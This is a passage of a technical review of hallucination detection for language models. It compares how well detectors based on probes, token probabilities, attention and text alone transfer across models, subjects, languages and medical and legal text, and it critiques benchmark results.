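The full detector does much better. In the main experiment, Deng's group trained it on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested it on the third, with eight target models in all. The table shows average AUCs over the seven benchmarks for the Llama targets.

| Target model | Best transferred probe | Best method without training | CHORD |
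|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The best training-free method was InterrogateLLM, which reconstructs the question from the answer and treats a poor match with the original as a sign of hallucination. CHORD beat it on every benchmark for every target, though the margin on coding problems averaged only 0.04.

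CHORD's performance depends on both relation-aware attention and training with held-out models. Its AUC, averaged over all eight targets, fell from 0.80 to 0.71 without relation-aware attention and to 0.73 with ordinary training. InterrogateLLM averaged 0.72, so either change removes all or nearly all of CHORD's advantage. Removing only the token, layer or block relations lowered the AUC less, to about 0.76 each time.

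CHORD's ten baselines leave out the most obvious competitor, an observer, in which a source model with its own probe reads the target's answers. Anyone who can supply CHORD with the target's hidden states can usually also run neutral text through the target and fit a map, or run old labelled answers through it and train a new probe. CHORD would have to beat these simpler options to justify its complexity, and its near-chance baselines used neither a fitted map nor a new probe.

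Detectors can also score higher when their training data includes other answers to the test questions. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) measured this effect for ACT-ViT, a 2025 detector that arranges hidden states from many layers and tokens in a grid and processes the grid much like an image. On TruthfulQA answers by Qwen2.5-7B, ACT-ViT had an AUC of 0.85 when training and test questions were separate, and 0.88 when they could overlap. On TyDiQA-GP, another question set, the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.87. Different models tend to fail on the same questions, so shared questions could also raise scores in a cross-model test.

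ACT-ViT compresses its grid to a fixed number of token positions, 100 by default, so it can handle answers of different lengths. This compression does not match the features of one model to those of another, so a trained ACT-ViT has the same alignment problem as a simple probe.

### Token probabilities and identities

Another approach is to give the detector inputs that have roughly the same meaning in every model. Output probabilities are the natural choice because they are on the same scale in every model. LOS-Net, a detector from 2026, uses the probability of each token in the answer and the probabilities of the most likely alternatives at that position.

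These numbers do not show which tokens were competing. An even probability split between "1867" and "1871" reflects uncertainty about a fact, while one between "born" and "raised" may reflect only a choice of wording. LOS-Net would receive the same input in both cases. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces GURI, which adds the identities of the ten most probable tokens at each step.

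Different models have different vocabularies, so GURI splits every candidate with one shared tokenizer. Each piece has a fixed random vector of 3,072 numbers, and a candidate's code is the average of its pieces' vectors. A small network combines the code with the probability, and a transformer processes the sequence for the whole answer. The random vectors contain no information about meaning, but they worked better than vectors from a trained language model in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

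Both detectors were trained on answers from one of three models (Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B) and tested on all three. These AUCs are averages calculated from the full results.

| Dataset | LOS-Net, same model | LOS-Net, other models | GURI, same model | GURI, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Natural Questions with passages | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

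GURI beat LOS-Net in 17 of the 18 cross-model tests. It also beat a simple confidence score from the target model in 17, while LOS-Net did so in only 7. Still, GURI's score dropped by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was moved to another model, much more than the observers' scores did in Obeso's grid. In its one complete failure, a detector trained on Ministral scored 0.50 on Llama's answers to HotpotQA. Transfer from Llama to Ministral scored 0.69. Goldshtein and colleagues checked that the identity codes had loaded properly but found no explanation for the failure.

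The poor results for LOS-Net suggest that probabilities are less comparable across models than they look. A probability of 0.6 may be a warning sign in a model that is confident in nearly everything it writes, but normal in another model. The experimental setup may also have made transfer harder. The researchers disabled the usual stopping rule, so every open-weight answer ran to exactly 100 tokens, including any text the model produced after it had finished answering. This extra text probably differs a lot between models. An answer also counted as correct if the reference string appeared anywhere in those 100 tokens.

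Unlike methods based on hidden states, GURI can work with data that some commercial interfaces supply. When trained and tested on GPT-4.1's answers, it averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for LOS-Net.

### Attention patterns

Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each earlier token, and they can also be put on a common scale. Lookback Lens (2024) fits a simple classifier to the share of attention that each head gives to the supplied document rather than the newly written text. The idea is that a model will probably attend less to its source when its output departs from it. Lookback Lens can score individual tokens, and *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses it as a baseline for that task.

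*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that describe images. For each token, its detector uses the attention that every head in every layer gives to the image, plus four summary numbers, including how evenly the attention is spread over all earlier tokens. It then summarises these features over the tokens leading up to a noun and predicts whether that noun will name an object that is not in the image. The aim is to flag an error before the model writes it, so that a corrective method can be applied.

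The cross-model test used Qwen3VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL | Qwen3VL | 0.91 | 86% | 13% |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3VL | 0.80 | 83% | 34% |
| InternVL3.5 | InternVL3.5 | 0.91 | 87% | 20% |
| Qwen3VL | InternVL3.5 | 0.86 | 93% | 34% |

The transferred detectors still rank segments fairly well, but they raise far more false alarms. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because InternVL3.5-8B contains a Qwen3 language model and both systems have 36 layers with 32 heads each, so heads in the same position may have similar roles. Models with different numbers of layers or heads would first need some way to match them up.

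Attention features don't always transfer either. LapEigvals, one of the probes Deng and colleagues tested, uses a mathematical summary of attention maps and averaged about 0.50 on unseen model families. Hu and colleagues conclude that differences in attention limit direct transfer. For Qwen3.5-9B, which has a different attention design, they trained a new detector and got an AUC of 0.88.

### From answers to spans

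Most of these methods would need changes before they could highlight a wrong date.

| Method | What it scores now | What marking spans would take |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped probes (Sadeghi and Becker) | The last token of a supplied answer | A span-level probe, and a map that works throughout the text |
| CHORD | A whole answer | Separate outputs for tokens in place of one pooled vector |
| GURI | A whole answer | Training on token labels, with an output at each step |
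| HALMES | The text leading up to an object noun | Labels for names, dates and other phrases |
| Lookback Lens | Single tokens | A rule for joining tokens into spans |

Mapped probes look the most promising, because a linear probe can score each hidden state separately. Their weak point is the maps, since Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs to the last token of each text, Sudakov and colleagues also used only final tokens, and a model may represent things differently in the middle of a sentence. Two tokenizers may also split "1871" differently, so the hidden states of their tokens don't line up one to one. Fitting the map at the ends of words would avoid this mismatch, because both models have processed the same text by then.

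The existing span-level data would make this easy to test. A researcher could train a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, use unlabelled text to fit a word-by-word map from Mistral-Small-24B's hidden states to Llama's, and then apply the probe to the mapped states to score the entities in Mistral's answers. A new probe trained on Mistral with the same labels would serve as the baseline. Transferring a LoRA probe would be harder, because its adapters change Llama's hidden states and the map would have to predict the changed states.

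## Do detectors that read only text carry over to new generators?

Detectors that read only text can carry over to new generators, but not reliably. In the most direct test, a detector trained on one model's mathematical solutions still worked on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but lost over a third of its score on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding Gemini's solutions to the training data barely helped, so unfamiliar style is probably not the main cause. A new kind of text, such as code, can lower scores as much, but new training data recovers most of the loss.

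### How these detectors work

A text-only detector needs nothing from inside the generator, so it avoids the problem of matching one model's hidden states to another's. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses ModernBERT, an encoder, meaning a language model that reads text in both directions and doesn't generate any. The model takes the source document, question and answer as a single input, and a classifier gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a span. A probe on an ordinary language model can use only the text up to the token it scores, but an encoder can also use the text after it. If an answer gives 1871 as Curie's birth year and later says that she turned 24 in 1891, the encoder can use the later clause when it scores "1871".

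Training adjusts the whole model, so the detector can learn more from its labelled text than a linear probe can, including the tendencies of the generators that produced the text. If those generators often invented opening hours for restaurants, the detector might learn to flag opening hours, and would then raise false alarms on a generator that invents them less often.

LettuceDetect, which reads only text, is trained on RAGTruth. Its large version, with 396 million parameters, reaches an F1 of 0.79 on whole responses and 0.59 on spans. *SOPO* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model beat the previous best F1 on RAGTruth by 4.4 points. But the same six generators wrote RAGTruth's training and test responses, so these scores don't measure how well the detectors work on responses from other generators.

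### Training on one generator's mathematical errors

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained the TokenHD detectors in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* on mathematical solutions from a single generator, GPT-4o-mini. About 49,000 solutions remained after filtering. In this paper, a hallucination is a false step, such as a wrong calculation or an invalid inference.

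Four critic models label the training text: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each critic checks a solution several times and quotes the passages it considers wrong. The quotations often differ slightly from the original, so o4-mini matches them to the exact text, which raises the share of usable quotations from 64% to 98%. If critic $k$ marks token $i$ in a fraction $a_{ik}$ of its checks, the token's label is

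$$\bar a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\,a_{ik},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k=1$$

Min and colleagues choose the weights $w_k$ that bring the labels closest to reference labels on a small validation set. The weights are about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and almost zero for the fourth critic. A token that o4-mini never marks therefore gets a label of at most 0.40, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. The other critics still affect training because the detector learns from the fractional labels. Detectors trained on o4-mini's labels alone did worse.

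The detectors are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They score every token directly, without writing out any reasoning. Two measures summarise their performance:

$$S_{\text{incor}}=100\times\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad S_{\text{cor}}=100\times\frac{\text{unmarked tokens}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

$S_{\text{incor}}$ is the token-level F1 on solutions that contain errors. $S_{\text{cor}}$ covers fully correct solutions, where every mark is a false alarm. Suppose a flawed solution has 20 false tokens, and the detector marks 25 tokens, 15 of them false. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and $S_{\text{incor}}$ is 67. If the detector marks 6 of the 300 tokens in a correct solution, $S_{\text{cor}}$ is 98. A detector could score this high and still show users a false highlight in every correct solution.

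GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels. The next table gives results on Math-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

| Detector size | $S_{\text{incor}}$ before training | $S_{\text{incor}}$ after training | $S_{\text{cor}}$ after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.86 | 63.64 | 94.83 |
| 1.7B | 24.00 | 64.39 | 98.06 |
| 4B | 42.23 | 64.61 | 98.10 |
| 8B | 49.45 | 64.55 | 98.71 |

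Before training, larger models are much better at finding errors. After training, the smallest model scores within a point of the largest on flawed solutions, although it raises more false alarms on correct ones. On harder olympiad problems, scores range from 65 to 68. Size therefore matters less here than it did for checking facts, possibly because much of what the detectors learn is where GPT-4o-mini tends to go wrong, which takes less mathematical ability than solving the problem.

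The trained detectors also beat GPT-4.1 (46.60) and QwQ-32B (55.05), two of the critics that labelled their training data, but not o4-mini (71.39). Small differences in these scores mean little, because in a separate check of the thresholds, the same 8B detector scored 60.73 on Math-500 at the default settings, almost four points below the main result.

### Why was Gemini harder?

Min and colleagues tested the 8B detector on Math-500 solutions by three other generators, with $S_{\text{cor}}$ held at about 96. Its performance carried over to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but on Gemini 2.0 Flash $S_{\text{incor}}$ was only 41.42.

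They then retrained the detector on a mixture that also included Gemini's math solutions and code written by both Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. The score on Gemini's math rose only to 42.47. The added data should have helped more if Gemini's unfamiliar style were the only problem. But Gemini may have solved most of the added math problems correctly, which would have left few new errors to learn from.

Gemini's errors may also be harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges wrote out their reasoning and gave one verdict per answer. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers they rejected. Gemini 2.0 Flash was probably the best at mathematics of the four generators in the TokenHD tests, so its errors may be subtle, such as a missed case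 rather than a slip in arithmetic.

Harder problems alone can't explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and the chance that a judge rejects a wrong answer. TokenHD's results are consistent with this finding. Its 8B detector scored 68.88 on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to the 2025 AIME, which is much harder than Math-500.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. Three leading models checked the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematical problems, and they judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones. The paper infers that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the models did better than a verifier that accepts every step. Such a verifier's accuracy would equal the share of steps that were correct.

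Part of the drop may come from F1 itself. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the false tokens in a flawed solution and wrongly marks 3% of the rest. If 15% of the tokens are false, its F1 is 0.75. If only 3% are false, its F1 is 0.52, although the detector works just as well. Gemini's score would fall for the same reason if its errors made up a smaller share of each solution.

The test labels could also affect the scores. On GPT-4o-mini's solutions, GPT-5 and o3 each scored above 80 against labels that combined their judgements. If they agreed less about Gemini's errors, the highest achievable score would be lower. Comparing their separate labels on Gemini's solutions would test this, and human experts could then mark the solutions where the two models disagree.

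### From mathematics to science and code

When the generator stayed the same, changing the subject did not lower the detector's scores at first. The 8B detector, still trained only on mathematics, scored 65 on graduate-level science questions, 66 on olympiad physics and 64 on questions about financial reports. Answers to these questions resemble mathematical solutions, with a chain of steps and often a calculation.

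Code was harder. The next table gives $S_{\text{incor}}$ and $S_{\text{cor}}$ for the original detector and two ways of extending it. Code-Elo is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Detector | Math-500, GPT-4o-mini | Code-Elo, GPT-4o-mini | Math-500, Gemini | Code-Elo, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 64.55 / 98.71 | 49.37 / 98.95 | 41.42 / 95.92 | 22.35 / 94.66 |
| Mixed training | 64.56 / 98.63 | 73.61 / 95.14 | 42.47 / 97.24 | 68.21 / 91.01 |
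| Average of two detectors | 48.75 / 93.53 | 68.00 / 91.29 | 33.42 / 61.09 | 67.23 / 91.14 |

Mixed training raised the score on GPT-4o-mini's code by 24 points and on Gemini's code by 46, with no loss on mathematics, but it also caused more false alarms on correct code. The gap between the two generators on code shrank from 27 points to about 5. The same retraining failed on Gemini's mathematics, so its success on Gemini's code makes it less likely that Gemini's text is difficult in general.

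The last row shows an attempt to avoid retraining on everything. Min and colleagues trained separate detectors for mathematics and code from the same Qwen3 model, then averaged each pair of corresponding weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_{\text{math}}+\theta_{\text{code}}\right)$$

The merged detector does nearly as well on code as the one trained on mixed data, but scores 16 points lower on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics and marks 39% of the tokens in Gemini's correct solutions as hallucinated. More elaborate ways of merging do no better overall, and one of them, DARE-Merging, marks 73% of those tokens. Merging takes less compute than retraining, but these losses are too large for a detector that has to handle both code and mathematics.

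Transfer between tasks can also work in ordinary prose. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trained a detector by reinforcement learning on only RAGTruth's question-answering data, and the detector's F1 on business descriptions rose from 72.2 to 81.4. This is a large gain, but from a low starting point. Kovács and Recski list an F1 of 78.3 for GPT-4 Turbo on whole business descriptions, with 100% recall but only 64% precision, so a detector can score almost as well by flagging nearly everything.

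### Training on 24 generators

Unlike TokenHD, PsiloQA contains text from many generators. To build it, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, had GPT-4o write questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Then 24 other models answered the questions without seeing the passages, which produced many natural errors. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and marked the words that disagreed with them.

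Labelling about 70,000 answers cost $535, or less than a cent each. The long answers of Obeso's group cost $0.70 each to label; these cost less because they are short and GPT-4o already has the evidence. On 100 English answers, GPT-4o's marks had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.71 with the combined marks of three people, and the people's marks had an IoU of 0.77 with one another. IoU is the character-overlap measure from the Mu-SHROOM competition.

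Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT, a multilingual encoder with 307 million parameters, on the English part of PsiloQA, on RAGTruth's question-answering responses, or on both. They tested it on three other datasets. Average precision (AP) here scores a ranking of characters instead of tokens.

| Test set | Measure | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
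| Mu-SHROOM, English | IoU | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| | AP | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HalluEntity | IoU | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| | AP | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| FAVA | IoU | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| | AP | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

PsiloQA's advantage is clearest on Mu-SHROOM, but PsiloQA took its generators from Mu-SHROOM, so the test mostly uses models whose text the detector saw in training. A score of 0.40 on Mu-SHROOM is poor, since marking every character in the English answers scores 0.35 (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

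HalluEntity, the ChatGPT biographies that Yeh's group labelled, is a better test. The detector trained on PsiloQA did better on it than the one trained on RAGTruth, even though RAGTruth includes responses by GPT-3.5, which is closely related to ChatGPT or perhaps the same model. PsiloQA may have helped because its errors resemble those in the biographies. In both, the generator answered from memory and got facts wrong, whereas RAGTruth's generators were given documents and wrote things the documents didn't support. However, the test has only 157 biographies, and the IoU scores differ by 0.03.

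The comparison also does not show that having more generators helps, because PsiloQA has about 23,000 English examples and the RAGTruth subset about 5,000. A fair test would hold the number of examples fixed and vary only the number of generators. On FAVA, which contains errors inserted on purpose, neither training set produced a useful detector.

### Other languages

The same encoder usually did better when trained on all 14 languages than on one. On PsiloQA's own test set, IoU improved in every language except English, for example from 0.46 to 0.58 in Arabic. On Mu-SHROOM, it improved in 12 of 14 languages, and German rose from 0.38 to 0.64. German had only about 1,500 examples in PsiloQA, so it had a lot to gain from training on the other languages. Finnish fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

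The multilingual training data always included the language under test, so the experiment shows that examples in other languages help, but not how well a detector works in a language it has never trained on. The closest evidence on that comes from the smaller LettuceDetect model, which trained only on English. Its IoU on PsiloQA was 0.43 in English, 0.17 in Hindi and 0.56 in Finnish. The surprisingly high Finnish score probably reflects the data. On Mu-SHROOM's Finnish answers, marking every character scores 0.49, so a high IoU is easier to reach there.

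Another way to train a detector for a new language is to translate an existing dataset. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (Taş, El Huseyni and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma 3 27B to translate RAGTruth into Turkish, with instructions to preserve the tags around hallucinated words. Its best detector reached an F1 of 0.73 on the translated test set. However, the errors in the translated data are still those that six models made in English. A model writing in Turkish may make different errors, such as wrong case endings that change who did what to whom, and a translated corpus would contain few of those.

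### From documents to code and tool output

The original LettuceDetect fails on programming tasks. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) tested its large version on answers from a coding assistant that proposes changes to existing software. Its span F1 was 0.17. Its F1 on whole answers was 0.68, but flagging every answer would score 0.67 because half of them contain an error. Two much larger general models, prompted but not trained for the task, reached a span F1 of at most 0.22.

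The likely reason is that what counts as supported depends on the task. A claim in a news summary is a hallucination if it is missing from the article, but a correct software fix consists largely of lines that appear nowhere in the supplied files. The general models often marked such lines as made up, even though they followed from the request.

Kovács and colleagues therefore built about 74,000 new examples from code, the output of programming tools, research papers, project documentation and Wikipedia. They started with correct answers and had a language model replace small pieces with plausible errors. For example, if it replaces the name of a real function with an invented one, only the invented name counts as hallucinated. This gives exact labels with little effort. They combined the new examples with RAGTruth and PsiloQA and trained two detectors, a version of mmBERT and a 2-billion-parameter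 Qwen3.5 model. The Qwen model lists the unsupported passages instead of scoring tokens, and a program then finds those passages in the answer. The table gives span F1.

| Test answers | Errors | Qwen3.5-2B | mmBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project documentation | Inserted | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Wikipedia | Inserted | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Research papers | Inserted | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Tool output | Inserted | 0.72 | 0.59 |
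| Code | Inserted | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| PsiloQA | Natural | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Training on code clearly helps with code, but the test doesn't involve a new generator, because Gemma 4 31B inserted the errors in both the training and test data. The test used different software projects, so the detector couldn't memorise particular answers, but it could learn the kind of mistake Gemma inserts when asked. Real mistakes by a coding assistant may be larger and less tidy. The Qwen detector's lowest score in the table is on RAGTruth's natural errors, even though it had trained on text by the same six generators.

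Broader training seems to have done little harm to performance on ordinary text. According to the model card for LettuceDetect's *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, adding code data doesn't reduce performance on prose. On whole RAGTruth responses, F1 rose from 0.79 for the old large detector to 0.82 for the new one. For spans, however, it fell from 0.589 to 0.574, even though the new model has about five times as many parameters. The new encoder also scored slightly below the old base version, at 0.528 against 0.554. In all of these comparisons, the underlying model differs as well as the training data. Training the same Qwen model on RAGTruth alone would show whether the code examples caused the small drop.

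The new detector scored higher on PsiloQA than the mmBERT that Rykov and colleagues trained only on that dataset. Its IoU was 0.72 against 0.71 in English, and 0.69 against 0.62 averaged over all 14 languages. The English scores are already about as high as GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators, so further gains in English might only mean that a detector imitates GPT-4o's labels more closely.

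The model card also concludes, on weak evidence, that scaling up doesn't help. A sibling model with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.51 on code, but it comes from a different model family and uses only about 1 billion of its parameters for each token.

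## Do detectors trained on general facts work on medical and legal text?

Detectors can rank false names, dates and quantities above correct ones about as well in medical answers as in general ones, but the best evidence comes from probes whose training data already included medicine. The closest thing to a span-level test of transfer from general to medical text used artificial errors, and the detector found the error in just over half of the statements. There seems to be no span-level test of transfer to legal text. One study trained detectors on trivia and tested them on legal questions, with one label per answer, and the detectors did little better than guessing.

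### Biographies as a test bed

Research on marking individual errors often starts with biographies. HalluEntity, by Yeh and colleagues, labels 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. It builds on an existing dataset that splits each biography into short factual sentences and marks each one true or false. For example, "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949" yields a true sentence about his nationality and a false one about his birth date. GPT-4o matched these verdicts to phrases in the original text, and the researchers checked and corrected the matches. This produced 18,785 labelled phrases, averaging 1.6 words each.

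Names and dates suit this method because they have clear boundaries and usually state one fact that a person can look up. Replacing a wrong date with the right one makes the sentence true. Names and dates are also often wrong. In these biographies, 36% of numbers and 31% of proper nouns belong to hallucinated phrases, compared with 12% of prepositions. The error rate rises from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 36% in the last six.

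A detector could do fairly well on biographies by learning these regularities, even if it has learned little about the people in them. Medical advice may follow other patterns. An answer can name every drug correctly but give the wrong advice about when to take them.

### Medical questions from HealthBench

Obeso and colleagues ran the main medical test on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations between a model and either a layperson or a healthcare professional. They kept only single-turn English prompts, removed refusals, and tested each Llama model's probes on 1,500 of its answers. No HealthBench prompts appeared in training. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B, scored on spans the annotator had already marked.

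| Method | LongFact | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 |
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 |

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, while all three uncertainty measures did worse. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. HealthBench is therefore probably not just an easier test, and the probes seem to use more than the uncertainty these measures capture.

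But the probes' training data, LongFact++, includes medical topics. HealthBench therefore tests whether the probes work on new prompts, many closer to what patients ask, but not whether probes trained without medical text would do as well. A researcher could test this by removing the medical answers from the group's released annotations, retraining a linear probe and running it on HealthBench again. An AUC that stayed near 0.87 would be good evidence of transfer to medicine.

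The same applies to law, because LongFact++ also covers legal topics and landmark court cases. In one of the paper's illustrations, a probe flags an invented detail in a legal answer, that something happened "at his residence in San Diego". This doesn't show that a detector trained on other subjects works on law. The LongFact++ test set includes legal prompts, but the reported AUC (0.927 for the larger model's LoRA probe) combines them with medical, biographical and citation prompts.

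### Wrong advice about real drugs

The HealthBench labels come from the annotation pipeline that produced the training labels, and they mostly cover entities. This matters in an example from the paper's appendix, a treatment plan that Llama-3.3-70B wrote for a woman with bipolar disorder who became manic three days after giving birth. The plan suggested 600 to 900 mg of lithium a day, which Obeso's group consider too little for acute mania. It also described lithium as generally compatible with breastfeeding, which they say overstates its safety.

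The pipeline could catch the first error, because it checks quantities in context. The second is harder to catch because lithium is a real drug and the mistake is in what the answer says about it. The annotator catches some of these relation errors, but the group lists them as a core limitation of their method. An answer can also be dangerous because it omits a warning, which leaves no false span to mark.

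The instructions also tell the annotator to ignore errors due to "small technicalities" and look for clear fabrications. This is reasonable for biographies, where a slightly imprecise job title does little harm. In medicine, the annotator might dismiss a dose meant for a different age group as a technicality, even though that error could hurt someone.

The AUC is computed only on spans the annotator marked, so unmarked errors don't lower it. The HealthBench score of 0.906 therefore measures how well the probe separates true from false details in medical answers, and is much weaker evidence that the probe would flag bad advice to a patient.

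### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, reached a far more negative conclusion about transfer. Their detectors use individual neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks, which are the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the input, and an output vector, which is fixed. The neuron adds its output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the hidden state. Its score is

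$$s_j = a_j\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_j \rVert_2$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $\lVert \mathbf{v}_j \rVert_2$ is the length of its output vector. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 scores 1. A high score means that the neuron changes the hidden state a lot.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 such neurons each, so every question produces about 459,000 scores. (The paper lists 917,000, twice the number its own dimensions give.) A logistic regression uses these scores to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Training penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which makes most weights exactly zero. The few neurons with nonzero weights are the "hallucination neurons". Earlier research had found such neurons with trivia questions, and Vaddi and Vaddi asked whether they also predict wrong answers in other subjects.

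The experiment used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets: TriviaQA for general knowledge, CaseHOLD for law, and others for financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and vulnerabilities in code. None of the datasets was medical. Each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had one classifier per domain, which was tested on all six domains. The results form a transfer matrix, a six-by-six table with training domains as rows and test domains as columns. The diagonal holds the six within-domain scores, and the other 30 cells hold the transfer scores.

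The average AUC was 0.783 when classifiers were trained and tested on the same domain and 0.563 when the domains differed. The next table gives the results for classifiers trained or tested on law, averaged over the five models. A classifier trained and tested on law scored 0.796.

| Other domain | Trained on law, tested on the other domain | Trained on the other domain, tested on law |
|---|---|---|
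| General knowledge | 0.525 | 0.582 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.556 | 0.595 |
| School science | 0.698 | 0.722 |
| Moral judgement | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Code vulnerabilities | 0.517 | 0.507 |

A classifier trained on general knowledge had an AUC of 0.582 when tested on law. None of the five models did well on this test, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.63.

### Does the neuron study show that hallucination differs by subject?

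Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that models use different neurons when they hallucinate about different subjects. But their datasets also differ in the task and in what counts as a hallucination. For trivia questions, the model states a fact in free text. In CaseHOLD, it chooses which of five statements gives the holding of a case, meaning the legal rule the court decided. In the financial dataset, a "hallucination" is a wrong label for a sentence about a company, such as positive when the annotators chose neutral. In the moral dataset, it is a disagreement with the expected judgement. Most people wouldn't call these errors hallucinations, and none of them involves marking a span.

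Law and science were the exception to the poor transfer, perhaps for a similar reason. They transferred best to each other, and on Mistral-7B the AUCs reached 0.87 and 0.85, close to the within-domain scores. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects need structured reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets, so the classifiers may have learned signs of a model's uncertainty between lettered options. A shared format isn't always enough, since moral judgement and code both have two possible answers and transferred badly. The code classifiers had little to transfer, though, because their average AUC was only 0.585 even on code.

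The test sets are small. After filtering, the legal ones had between 82 and 230 examples, and the smallest set, for moral judgement with Llama, had 26. The paper also gives two scores for Llama's legal classifier on its own domain, 0.747 in one table and 0.862 in another. The 95% confidence interval for the second score, 0.783 to 0.942, excludes the first.

A thousand questions are also very few for choosing among hundreds of thousands of neurons. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with different random seeds, on average only 47% of the neurons chosen in either of two runs were chosen in both. This weakens the case for separate neurons for each subject, because the selected neurons vary a lot even when the subject stays the same.

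Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a likely reason for the instability. They trained classifiers on the neurons of a single layer to predict wrong answers to medical questions, again with one label per answer. AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across four models. For BioMistral-7B, a version of Mistral with extra biomedical training, the selected neurons gave an AUC of 0.808 and 500 random neurons gave 0.807. Many neurons evidently carry much the same information, so many different small sets of them would work equally well in a classifier.

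The same classifiers worked well within their own domains, so unstable neuron selection can't fully explain the poor transfer. But it could contribute if neurons that are interchangeable on trivia behave differently on law. A classifier that happened to keep the wrong ones would then fail, even if other neurons still signalled errors. A probe on the whole hidden state, like those of Obeso's group, might be less vulnerable. Vankadaru's group trained and tested within medicine, so their results don't test transfer from general facts.

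Some evidence also suggests that signals in hidden states carry over to law. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses a probe trained only on medical questions to decide when Qwen2.5-7B should look something up, and applies it unchanged to 1,101 law questions. The model answered 42.2% correctly with 2.4 searches per question, compared with 40.0% for a method that made 4.5 searches and 28.5% with no searches. The probe seems to detect missing knowledge in both subjects. However, these figures measure answer accuracy, not error detection, and searches at random moments might have helped too. A control with 2.4 randomly timed searches per question would show how much the probe contributed.

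I think the neuron study is a good reason not to use a sparse classifier trained on trivia for legal questions, but it is weak evidence about whether a span-level probe trained on long factual answers would detect an invented case name.

### Marking errors in medical statements

Chen, Lu and colleagues (*MedHal-Loc*, 2026) tested whether detectors point to the right words in medical text. They took correct statements based on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and had a language model insert one error into each. The model could swap one medical term for another, change a relation, name the wrong mechanism or invent a result, such as a median survival of 27 months. They recorded each change, so they knew exactly where every error was.

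One of the detectors was FAVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that marks spans. Its own benchmark covers open-domain text, and if its training text was equally general, this is the closest test of span-level transfer to medicine. FAVA marked something in 85% of the 295 statements, and its marks overlapped the real error in 55%, compared with about 19% expected by chance. It did best on changed relations (67%) and swapped terms (64%), and worst on invented content (33%).

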